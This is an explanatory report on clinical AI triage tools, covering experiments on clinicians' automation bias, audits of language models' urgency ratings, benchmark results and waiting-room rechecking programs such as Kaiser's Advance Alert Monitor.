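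That is a useful gain, though the true figure could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it's unclear which of them helped. The light may also help less in a hospital, because the researchers inserted the trial's errors themselves, and another model may easily spot a mistake that it would not have made. If all the models misjudge the same unusual patient, the light turns green beside a wrong answer, and a physician may then trust that answer more than they would without the light.

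### What clinicians do when the tool abstains

In selective prediction, or abstention, a tool withholds the predictions most likely to be wrong and tells the user that it has done so. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested this safeguard at the University of Michigan in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They found that a clinician whose tool withholds a prediction can be worse off than one who has no tool.

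Researchers recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes, and a patient can have any combination of them. Clinicians treat pneumonia with antibiotics, heart failure with drugs that remove fluid, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease with steroids. The researchers used 45 real cases in which several physicians had established the causes from the records.

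Each clinician worked through nine cases online, the first three without AI. In the other six, a model trained on X-rays, laboratory results, vital signs and demographic data rated each cause from unlikely to likely. Clinicians were randomly assigned to see either every prediction or a version that replaced the wrong ones with the message "the model defers to you". At least three of the six cases included a wrong prediction.

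The results below cover only those predictions.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The researchers estimated each row with a separate statistical model, so the rows don't fit together exactly.

Wrong AI predictions led clinicians to overtreat and undertreat more often. Withholding those predictions removed almost all of the extra overtreatment but did not reduce the extra undertreatment. Clinicians left out 31 of every 100 treatments that patients needed when they had no AI, and 42 when they were told that the AI was deferring to them, about as many as when they saw a wrong prediction.

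After the three cases without AI, clinicians in the abstaining group had to confirm that a deferral did not mean the patient was free of the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some still took it to mean that. They also suggest that the predictions still on the screen drew attention away from the missing one. Suppose a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, and the tool rates heart failure as likely but defers on pneumonia. The clinician has a good explanation for the breathlessness, treats the heart failure, and may stop looking for other causes.

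Developers usually calculate the benefit of abstention from old data, using clinicians' unaided decisions for the patients on whom the tool abstains. Suppose a tool abstains on 200 patients who need treatment. The calculation assumes that clinicians will miss 31% of them, or 62 patients. If clinicians respond to the abstention as they did in this experiment, they will miss 84, and a test that leaves out their response won't count the additional 22.

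The experiment favored abstention in one way, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold. The tool therefore hid every wrong prediction and only a few correct ones, which no real tool could do. However, the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the later omissions. But if tired clinicians had just ordered less, they would also have given fewer unneeded treatments, and the rate of unneeded treatment hardly changed.

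Experience with such tools may help. The rate of omitting needed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in practice, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had. The researchers did not design the study to compare these groups, and those who had used one were also older and more often physicians, so familiarity with the tools may not explain the difference. Omission rates rose by similar amounts among physicians (11 points) and among nurse practitioners and physician assistants (10 points).

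COMPOSER, a sepsis model that labels some patients "indeterminate", carries the same risk to a lesser degree. It gives those patients no score, so there is no partial answer on the screen to distract the nurse. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on wildlife conservation in which this all-or-nothing deferral reduced the harm from a faulty AI. Even so, the Michigan result is a reason to test how nurses respond to the label before relying on it.

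### Are wrong downgrades easier to accept than wrong upgrades?

Nurses may be more likely to accept wrong AI advice when it lowers a patient's urgency than when it raises it. Accepting a higher level creates immediate work, because somebody has to find a bed and start an assessment, whereas accepting a lower one saves work. In a full department, colleagues may already be pressing the nurse to downgrade patients. A wrong downgrade may also seem plausible at the triage desk, since the patients most likely to receive one are those who don't look very ill.

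Nurses have far more to fear from missing a dying patient than from wrongly giving a healthy person a bed. That should make them suspicious of advice to lower a patient's urgency. Kaiser's nurses do seem to lean toward caution, since they overtriaged far more often than they undertriaged.

No published experiment appears to test the question directly. The closest evidence is the Michigan figures, which suggest the opposite. When the AI wrongly rated a condition as unlikely, the share of needed treatments that clinicians left out rose from 31% to 41%. When it wrongly rated a condition as likely, the share of unneeded treatments they gave rose from 40% to 55%. Of every 100 decisions where treatment was needed, 69 would have been right without the wrong advice, and the advice turned a net 10 of those (14%) into errors. Where treatment was not needed, 60 of every 100 would have been right, and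 the advice turned a net 15 of those (25%) into errors.

I would not read much into the difference, because the margins of error are wide and the researchers did not compare the two directions.

 Ordering an unneeded treatment also cost the participants nothing, whereas a triage nurse who accepts a wrong upgrade has to find a bed.

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* offers partial evidence from a case of chest pain. The patient should have been given a full dose of aspirin and sent to the emergency department, but only 12% of physicians chose this before seeing any AI advice. Another 62% wanted a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have sent the patient home for a week. Many of the gains in accuracy after AI assistance came on this question, so physicians will accept correct advice to treat a patient more urgently.

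*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* found that laypeople deciding how urgently to seek care often ignored incorrect recommendations. The researchers expect self-triage tools to lower the urgency people choose overall, because most users have minor problems and are very cautious without help. Most of these changes would be correct.

A direct test would be simple to design. On simulated shifts, some quiet and some crowded, nurses would record their own urgency level for each case and then see an AI recommendation that was right, one level too low or one level too high, in random order. The researchers would count how often nurses changed their level in each direction.

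### From the experiments to the triage desk

All of these experiments used written or simulated cases, and people may be more careless when no patient can be hurt. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports this concern, since many of the studies it covers that found automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task. When the participants were experts doing work similar to their own, three studies found much weaker bias and four found none. The concern applies less to the Michigan result because its participants were clinicians making a familiar kind of decision, but they were still filling in a survey for a $50 gift card.

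The error rates are also unrealistically high. Half of the recommendations in the flawed arm of the Pakistani trial contained errors. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on trauma care, made 3 of every 12 recommendations wrong to produce enough errors to study without causing participants to distrust the system. A good triage tool would be wrong less often, so users might check it less.

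*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) cites an experiment in which people agreed with an AI about 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate and 82% of the time when told it was 95% accurate. At those accuracies, if people agree equally often when the AI is wrong, they would accept about 30 wrong answers per 100 cases from the less accurate AI and 4 from the more accurate one. They would accept far fewer errors from the more accurate AI because it makes fewer, even though they would be slightly more likely to accept each one.

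Tajima uses data from laypeople predicting the outcomes of speed dates to estimate that an AI needs to be at least 89% accurate to keep errors below 10% when inexperienced nurses face complex tasks. The figure is a poor basis for purchasing decisions because the data did not come from nurses and the model leaves out the mistakes nurses make when they reject the AI's advice. Tajima calls the thresholds illustrative and says they still need testing with nurses.

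Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a study in a simulated intensive care unit, for which researchers designed unsafe recommendations that most clinicians would find inappropriate. A triage program's worst mistakes, however, are likely to look reasonable. The Michigan study avoided this problem by using errors that its model had made.

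Most of the experiments also concern diagnosis or treatment. A triage nurse has less time than a physician with a written case, but can gather more evidence by seeing and questioning the patient. *Intelligent decision support in medical triage* (van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) does report a triage experiment, set in a simulated pandemic, in which a computer gave some participants biased advice. The data suggest that people may not be able to correct the bias, but the paper describes the study as exploratory.

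Some experiments have included qualified nurses. Tajima describes one in which 223 physicians and nurses looked for skin damage around wounds. Correct AI advice raised the odds of a correct decision tenfold, and incorrect advice significantly reduced accuracy. More experienced staff were less easily misled, but the Ohio State researchers say years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes.

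No published experiment appears to have given emergency triage nurses deliberately wrong triage levels. Nurses who agreed most with TriageGO were also the most accurate, but this doesn't show what they would have decided alone. Research on triage nurses and AI has mostly measured attitudes. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, a survey at several hospitals, found that nurses thought better of AI triage where they felt safe to question its output.

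In interviews for *Role reconstruction and competency requirements of emergency nurses*, most emergency nurses said they check AI results by hand. However, the Ohio State participants also had the patient's data and still missed wrong predictions. A nurse who has already seen "level 4" on the screen may look for reasons to agree with it, so the check is likely to work better if the nurse chooses a level before seeing the program's.

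## Language models that judge urgency

When clinicians defer to a program, the harm depends on how often its advice is wrong and whether it rates urgency too high or too low. Researchers have tested language models for these errors using old hospital records, simulated conversations and written cases. The models are fairly good at picking out a sick patient from a complete record. They do worse when the record contains a stigmatizing label or when the facts arrive one at a time.

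### Labels that move a patient down the queue

UT Southwestern Medical Center's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how Philip Jarrett and colleagues at the Dallas center tested whether details of a patient's past can distort a model's judgment. Using emergency records from Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Massachusetts, they paired patients who had seemed equally ill on arrival, one of whom later deteriorated. They asked three open-source models which patient was more likely to get worse and which one staff should see first. Then they added a detail to the record and asked again.

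The rest of the record stayed the same, so any change in the answer came from the added detail or from random variation. The researchers also knew who had deteriorated, so they could tell a harmful change from a harmless one. The task was harder than the one in an earlier test by Williams and colleagues, who had GPT-4 compare 10,000 pairs of visits that nurses had triaged at different levels. HealthDay's *Large Language Models May Aid Emergency Department Triage* (2024) reports that the model did about as well as physicians who reviewed the records.

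With neutral records, all three models in the Dallas study picked the patient who would later deteriorate in well over half of comparisons. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports the results of 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of added detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused harmful changes in every model and at both hospitals. In the worst combination of model and hospital, 9.4% of comparisons switched away from the patient who later deteriorated. The worst figure for a history of psychiatric emergencies was 9.5%.

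Suppose a model picks the right patient in 700 of 1,000 pairs, where guessing would get 500. If the label, a single phrase in the record, makes the model switch to the wrong patient in 94 of those 700 pairs and changes nothing else, the model is right in 606. Its advantage over guessing falls by nearly half, from 200 pairs to 106.

The wording of a detail also mattered. The researchers compared "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" with "17 visits in the past 12 months", and "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". The second, stigmatizing version in each pair always did more harm, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

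These phrases differ in content as well as tone, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of stigma. But the difference in content does little to justify the lower urgency in the heroin example, because someone who injected heroin that day is at risk of an overdose or a bloodstream infection, which is a reason to see them sooner.

A better defense of the models is that frequent visitors may deteriorate less often than other patients who look equally ill, which would make giving them lower priority right on average. The experiment can't settle this, because the researchers added the label themselves. Kaiser's records give some reason to doubt it, though, because the patients its nurses undertriaged had used more health care recently than those they triaged correctly. A model that gives frequent visitors lower priority could repeat the nurses' mistake.

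Neither UT Southwestern's announcement nor Alexander's article names the three models, and Jarrett says the bias varies between models. A hospital would therefore have to test its own model. It could run each past record through it twice, with and without the count of earlier visits, and look for patients whose priority falls.

### Why audits disagree about race

Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful change in the Dallas study, but other researchers have found demographic effects. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested emergency triage across combinations of sex and race, and they describe the bias as pervasive in their title, *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) reports discriminatory effects from details that can stand in for a patient's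 background.

The findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers counted different things. Auditors usually change a patient's race and count any difference in the model's answer as bias. Jarrett's group counted only changes that led the model to give lower priority to a patient who later deteriorated. Omar and colleagues, whose work a later paper on triage conversations cites, found that language models rated marginalized groups as more urgent than other patients with identical symptoms. This bias can make other patients wait, but it would not lower the priority of patients whose records place them in those groups.

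"No consistent effect" is also compatible with a strong effect in one model and none in the other two. A hospital that buys the affected model would face that strong effect even if the average across the three models is small.

### Triage as a conversation unfolds

A completed record contains everything the nurse chose to ask about, but at the triage desk the nurse learns the facts one at a time and has to decide which matter. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models in both situations, using 425 emergency records from a Boston hospital database, 425 nurse-patient conversations that language models had generated from such records, and 50 conversations written by clinicians.

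Their measure of agreement is the quadratic weighted kappa. For each patient, they take the difference between the model's ESI level and the correct one and square it, so an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. They average these squares to get *D*. They then calculate *D*₀, the average they would expect if the same answers were dealt out to patients at random:

kappa = 1 − *D* / *D*₀

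The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the five levels are equally common and a model gets 80% of patients right and misses the rest by one level, *D* is 0.2, *D*₀ is about 4, and the score is 0.95. A model that puts every patient in level 3 scores 0 because *D* and *D*₀ are both 2, even though it is never wrong by more than two levels.

In one experiment with 50 of the generated conversations, the models and three expert clinicians could assign an urgency level or wait for more information at each of five points. The table compares the models' scores in this experiment with their scores on the complete records.

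| Model | Complete record | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.215 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.638 | 0.195 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.629 | 0.295 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.612 | 0.009 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.604 | 0.016 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.280 |

The clinicians scored 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943 on the same conversations, although the paper's abstract gives 0.929 as the top score. They usually waited until late in the conversation to commit to an answer, whereas most of the models did so a quarter or half of the way through.

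Waiting for more of the conversation would not have helped the models much. When Srirag and colleagues made them assign an urgency level at every point, their scores hardly improved after the first four turns, in which the patient says what is wrong. Deleting those turns changed the scores at every later point, while deleting turns from the middle of the conversation made almost no difference. The models relied mainly on the first complaint, a pattern psychologists call anchoring.

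When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to list danger signs from later in the conversation, both did so, and they listed more for sicker patients. But the models failed to use such signs when choosing an urgency level. In the four models whose answer probabilities the researchers could see, the probability of the correct level fell as the conversation went on. By the end, it was typically between a half and a sixth of its value after the first complaint.

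The six models' answers also clustered at levels 2 and 3. Every model undertriaged level 1 patients at every point, and most patients who belonged in levels 4 and 5 were rated more urgent than they were. The models agreed with one another more than with the correct levels, so a majority vote among them did not help. This agreement is a problem for any safeguard that uses one language model to check another.

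Nurses choose the right ESI level for about 59% of patients, so the clinicians' near-perfect agreement suggests that the generated conversations make the level more obvious than real patients do. The gap between clinicians and models may therefore be smaller in a real department. Clearer conversations should have helped the models too, so this probably doesn't explain their low scores. Srirag and colleagues ran the main tests with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, but switching it on did not help the larger models.

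In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, OpenAI's o1 outperformed doctors on emergency cases, even though it is older than any model in the table. That result is compatible with the ones in the table because the emergency comparison scored diagnoses rather than triage levels, and o1 worked from notes that staff had already written. Srirag and colleagues list the paper among evaluations that rely on completed records. A model can be better than a doctor at diagnosing from good notes and still be poor at judging urgency halfway through an interview.

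### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature for the general public, on 7 January 2026. It advises patients directly, so no nurse can overrule an urgency level that is too low. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). According to their log, the feature then ran on GPT-5-mini in "thinking" mode.

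They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with symptoms and history only and one that added measurements such as vital signs and blood tests. They then ran each of the 60 cases under 16 conditions. The patient was Black or White and a man or a woman, faced an obstacle to getting care or didn't, and had or hadn't heard a friend or relative play down the symptoms. For each of the 960 messages, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters:

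- A: monitor the problem at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Half of the cases had a single correct answer. On these, the tool did best in the middle of the scale, with 93% of answers correct at B and 77% at C. At A, the least urgent level, it overtriaged 65% of the time. At D, the most urgent, it undertriaged in 33 of 64 answers (52%), always by choosing C.

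The 52% error rate that made headlines (33 of 64 answers) comes from only two illnesses. One was an asthma attack that four doses from an inhaler had only partly relieved, and the other was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. Each illness had two versions, so the 64 answers come from four cases, each repeated 16 times. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors.

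A reviewer of Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper objected to resting such a claim on only four emergency cases, according to the peer-review file published with the paper. In response, the researchers added four classic emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers about these right. Across all six illnesses, it undertriaged the patient in 33 of 192 answers, or 17%. After seeing these results, the reviewer wrote that the tool seemed to handle emergencies better than the paper had first suggested. The reviewer also pointed out that the 16 conditions hardly changed the answers, so the study had not really run 960 separate tests.

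The difference between the original emergencies and the four added ones is the more useful finding. The tool recognized obvious emergencies but missed patients who were still fairly well and getting worse. In the asthma case, it noted signs of trouble but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In several answers on ketoacidosis, it named the condition correctly but still advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. Triage nurses are also most likely to leave patients like these in the waiting room.

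The same reviewer thought the prompts were unlike anything a patient would write and suggested letting the tool answer freely. The researchers replied that they had tested no other wording. They argued that their error rates were probably a lower limit, because real patients describe their symptoms less clearly. This is plausible, but real patients can also answer questions, and the prompt told the tool to choose a letter even if it would normally ask for more information. In a statement reported by NDTV's *ChatGPT Health Under-Assesses Emergencies, Big Study Warns Of Safety Risks* (2026), OpenAI said the test did not reflect typical use and that it continually updates the model.

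Reassurance from a friend or relative had some effect on the tool's recommendations. In cases where two neighboring urgency levels were both acceptable, the recommendation differed from the tool's usual one in 13.3% of answers with the reassurance and 3.3% without it. Ramaswamy and colleagues stress that most of these changes were toward less urgent care, but the majority was narrow, at 21 of 40. In the clear cases, the reassurance did not significantly change the rate of undertriage.

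Race had no significant effect, though the test was too small to rule one out. The tool undertriaged Black patients in 19 of 112 answers and White patients in 16 of 112. Those counts are compatible with Black patients having anywhere from half to more than seven times the odds of undertriage that White patients had.

The tool's stated confidence did not help identify its mistakes. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and differences in case difficulty explained most of that gap.

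The researchers also tested whether messages about suicidal thoughts triggered a banner with a crisis line number. In one scenario, the patient had thought of a method. The banner appeared in all 16 conversations when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood tests, even though blood tests don't measure suicide risk. Across seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 conversations, with no clear relation to the severity of the risk.

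### The same emergencies in a different format

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 cases to six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia. They first used the original prompts. Then they rewrote each case as a patient might put it, without changing the facts, and asked for either a free-text answer or a single letter.

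The table shows how often the answer was "go to the emergency department now". A range means the two language models that graded the free answers disagreed.

| Emergency | ChatGPT Health, original prompts | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's wording, free answer | Six models, patient's wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7–8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
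| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis with measurements | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3–6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| **Undertriaged** | **52%** | **17%** | **50%** | **21%** |

The 50% is hard to interpret because the scale has no letter for "today". C means within 24 to 48 hours, and D means now. In the free answers on ketoacidosis without measurements, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The graders scored this as C, but a physician on the team who audited a sample of the answers considered this sort of advice safe.

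A reader could reasonably judge the advice more harshly, because it relies on a patient who may be nauseated and drowsy from ketoacidosis to take a measurement and act on it. The advice is probably good if the patient follows every step but poor if they stop reading at "see a doctor today".

Requiring a model to answer with a letter can also lower the urgency it recommends. On an asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote themselves, GPT-5.2 chose the letter for emergency care in 4 of 25 runs but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose that letter but also recommended emergency care in all 25 free-answer runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

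Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the 52% depends heavily on how the test was set up. That criticism is fair, but ChatGPT Health also did worse than other models in the asthma case with measurements, where the patient's oxygen was low and carbon dioxide was building up in the blood. With the original prompt, the six other models chose D in all 12 runs, whereas ChatGPT Health chose C in 13 of 16. It also chose C in the retest, though that covered only one of the 16 conditions. The prompt can't explain why ChatGPT Health differed from the other models, so the cause is probably the model or OpenAI's settings for the product.

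The asthma case without measurements is a weaker basis for blame, because almost every model chose C in every format and the auditing physician did not share the original panel's view that the case required D.

### OpenEvidence on the same test

OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that looks up medical literature before it answers, missed far fewer emergencies than ChatGPT Health on the same 960 prompts. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, report that it undertriaged 12.5% of emergencies. It overtriaged 68% of the cases that patients could have monitored at home, only slightly more than ChatGPT Health's 65%. The abstract does not give a model version.

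Including measurements cut OpenEvidence's undertriage of emergencies from 25% to zero. ChatGPT Health undertriaged 56% of emergencies with measurements and 47% without. That difference could be due to chance, or normal values among the measurements may have led it to rate cases as less urgent. Reassurance from a friend or relative had no detectable effect on OpenEvidence.

OpenEvidence also declined to choose a level for 65 of the 960 prompts, all of them low-urgency cases without measurements. This is safer than declining to choose one for emergencies. But the comparison depends on the same four emergency cases, so a tool that happens to handle asthma well will look much safer than one that doesn't.

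Good results on emergencies are fairly common. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports that six models chose the right level for 89% of urological cases and generally recognized those that needed immediate care. Half of the 50 cases were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50%.

### AcuityBench: choosing a level and giving advice

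*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test. It combines 914 cases from five public collections, including online forum posts, messages to doctors and the ChatGPT Health cases, and uses the same four levels. For most cases, five emergency physicians each gave an independent rating. The benchmark contains 527 cases with one clear answer, about half of them emergencies.

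Each of 12 models answered every case in two formats. In one, it chose a lettered option. In the other, it replied as it would to a user, and GPT-4.1 rated the urgency the reply conveyed. GPT-4.1's ratings matched those of human graders about as often as the graders' ratings matched each other. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Correct, letter | Undertriaged, letter | Correct, conversation | Undertriaged, conversation |
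|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 7.1% | 71.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 2.5% | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.0% | 16.5% | 67.7% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 8.5% | 77.2% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 72.9% | 10.6% | 76.8% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 15.4% | 61.9% | 35.7% |

Buyers who compare triage tools only on accuracy can miss a difference in risk. GPT-5.4 was correct equally often in both formats, but in conversation it undertriaged more than twice as many cases, and its overtriage fell by about as much as its undertriage rose.

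All 12 models conveyed less urgency in conversation. For emergencies, they often opened with mild advice, such as calling a doctor, and gave the reasons to go to the emergency department later in the answer. The same tendency improved their answers to people with minor problems. This finding agrees with the free-answer result in the retest of the ChatGPT Health cases, but is based on about 260 emergencies instead of four.

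GPT-5-mini, the model behind ChatGPT Health in January, had the lowest overtriage of the 12 models when choosing a letter, and undertriaged more cases than any other model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The misses in the earlier test may therefore reflect a general tendency to undertriage, though OpenAI may have configured ChatGPT Health differently.

The newest models named in these tests are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all three companies have since released newer ones. The newer models may well choose urgency levels more accurately. Their conversational advice is less certain to be safer, because Claude Opus 4.7 had the best accuracy with letters but also one of the largest increases in undertriage in conversation.

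Linzmayer and colleagues also kept 217 cases on which the physicians disagreed, to see whether a model's answers would vary as the physicians' did. They asked each model about each case five times. If three of five physicians choose C and two choose D, a model that reflects their uncertainty should sometimes choose D. The models' answers generally varied less than the physicians', so a user would see little sign that the physicians had disagreed.

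GPT-5.4 was much better at describing physicians' disagreements than at resolving them. The researchers showed it the physicians' ratings and asked it to explain the dispute and choose an urgency level. An expert who reviewed 20 of the hardest cases scored every explanation at least 4 out of 5, but agreed with the model's choice in only 10 cases and with the physician panel's middle rating in only 6. In cases like these, a sentence explaining what is in doubt might help a nurse more than an urgency level.

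### SAFE-Triage: beyond the choice of level

A tool that talks to patients also has to ask the right questions and write a useful summary for the clinician. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) proposes SAFE-Triage, a set of tests that covers these tasks. Clinicians score a tool on 13 criteria, including whether it asked enough questions, whether a patient would understand and trust it, and whether its summary is complete. The researchers also repeat each case 20 times to see whether the tool's answer changes.

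The tests covered two tools. In the first, GPT-5.2 handled every step. In the second, a statistical model chose the ESI level and a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, and a language model (GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, depending on the experiment) wrote the text. When given the same case repeatedly, the second tool always gave the same ESI level, while the first tool gave its most common answer in 85% of runs.

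The statistical model was more consistent than GPT-5.2 but more dangerous. On 10,030 hospital records, it undertriaged 29.8% of patients, compared with 13.1% for GPT-5.2. For acute neurological complaints, which include strokes, the rates were 58.3% and 26.3%. The statistical model's true rates may be even higher, because the researchers tested it on the same records they had used to build it.

One likely reason is the handling of missing information. In the simulated interviews, any symptom the record didn't mention counted as a "no", and 78% of the answers the second tool received were negative. In the large test, the statistical model also treated unrecorded symptoms as absent. This is the same mistake as filling in a missing breathing rate with a normal value.

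Both tools did badly with the sickest patients. GPT-5.2 rated 67.1% of the patients nurses had put in level 1 as less urgent, though almost always by only one level. The second tool put 45.1% of them in level 3 or a less urgent level. Neither tool had the patients' vital signs or could see, as a nurse can, that someone is barely breathing. At a triage desk, staff would spot most of these patients without any software. A tool that patients use at home can get the same facts only by asking questions, and the clinicians scored both tools lowest on whether they had asked enough of them.

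The records came only from patients whom the hospital later admitted, and just 43 of the 10,030 were at level 4 or 5. The test therefore can't show whether someone could safely stay at home on either tool's advice.

Heerschap and colleagues also asked whether a language model could replace the clinicians who score the tools. GPT-5.2 and the clinicians both rated the first tool higher overall, but their scores for individual cases correlated only weakly, at about 0.19 on average. An automated grader may be good enough to compare two tools, but it isn't reliable enough to identify the patients whose cases a tool handled badly.

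## Checking the patient again

Any triage tool will rate some sick patients too low, so hospitals need ways to find them while treatment can still help. Staff can check everyone again after a set time, check the patients software flags, or respond when a patient or relative says something is wrong. A hospital can also restrict when anyone may lower a patient's urgency level.

### Timed checks in the waiting room

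The Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale has five levels, like ESI, but its guidelines also set how often nurses should reassess waiting patients. The last column of the table is based on the assumptions that nurses keep to this schedule and that a patient can get worse at any moment.

| Level | Time between checks | Average delay before a check finds a patient who has got worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continuous care | None |
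| 2 | 15 minutes | 7 to 8 minutes |
| 3 | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 4 | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 120 minutes | 60 minutes |

The time until the next check depends on the triage level, so a patient rated less urgent than they are also waits longer for the check that could catch the mistake. If a nurse puts a level 2 patient in level 4, the next check is due after an hour instead of 15 minutes. Under ESI, each department sets the timing of these checks.

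The Canadian schedule takes a lot of staff time. If 20 people are waiting, 12 at level 3, six at level 4 and two at level 5, they need 31 checks an hour. At four minutes each, that is just over two hours of work every hour, enough to occupy two nurses full time. A department with 20 people waiting is probably already short of nurses, so it is likely to fall behind when the checks matter most.

Compliance with rechecking is hard to audit. A nurse who looks across the waiting room and sees that a patient seems well may write nothing down, so the record can show fewer checks than nurses made. A recorded check may also have been only a glance, which doesn't reveal a falling blood pressure.

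A patient's urgency level can change after triage. *Beyond Vital Signs* (2026) examined 10,792 adults whom nurses at two Korean hospitals had put in level 4 or 5 during 2025, using a scale modeled on Canada's. By the time they left the department, 941 of these patients (8.7%) had a more urgent level. Most moved to level 3, but 54 moved to level 2 and one to level 1.

The treating physician decided on these changes, possibly long after a timed check would have been due. Some patients had got worse since triage, so their first level may have been reasonable. The study is good evidence that low levels often need correcting, but it did not test whether earlier checks improve patients' outcomes.

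### Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor

On hospital wards, software can direct the second check to the patients at highest risk. Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor does this in 21 hospitals in northern California. Every hour, a logistic regression built from 649,418 past hospital stays estimates each patient's chance of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours. An estimate of 8% or more triggers an alert, and there is about one alert a day for every 35 patients.

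A team of specially trained nurses now watches the alerts remotely, so ward staff don't see them and are spared the false alarms. Clinicians in the two pilot hospitals had the scores on their own screens, but Kaiser removed the scores when it expanded the program, according to *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020).

After an alert, a remote nurse reads the patient's chart. If the chart supports the alert, the nurse calls a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and contacts the physician. The physician may start treatment, move the patient to intensive care or arrange a palliative care consultation. The remote nurse then follows the case to make sure these steps happen.

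A remote nurse who reviews the chart and decides that an alert needs no call is lowering the patient's urgency based on the same record the software used. If the vital signs in that record are old, the nurse can't see whether the patient now looks worse.

AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023) reports that each Kaiser hospital dedicates the equivalent of 4.2 full-time nurses to rapid response, enough to keep one nurse with no regular patients on duty around the clock. This nurse must act on an alert within three hours, and compliance has stayed above 90%. According to Kaiser Permanente, nurses handle more than 16,000 alerts a year, or about two per hospital per day. The rapid response nurse therefore has time to visit other high-risk patients.

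### The 2020 evaluation

Kaiser introduced the program at 19 hospitals one after another between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, used the staggered start to form a comparison group. They retrospectively calculated scores for patients at hospitals that did not yet have the program and identified those who would have triggered an alert. This gave them 15,487 hospital stays with a live alert and 28,462 comparison stays without one.

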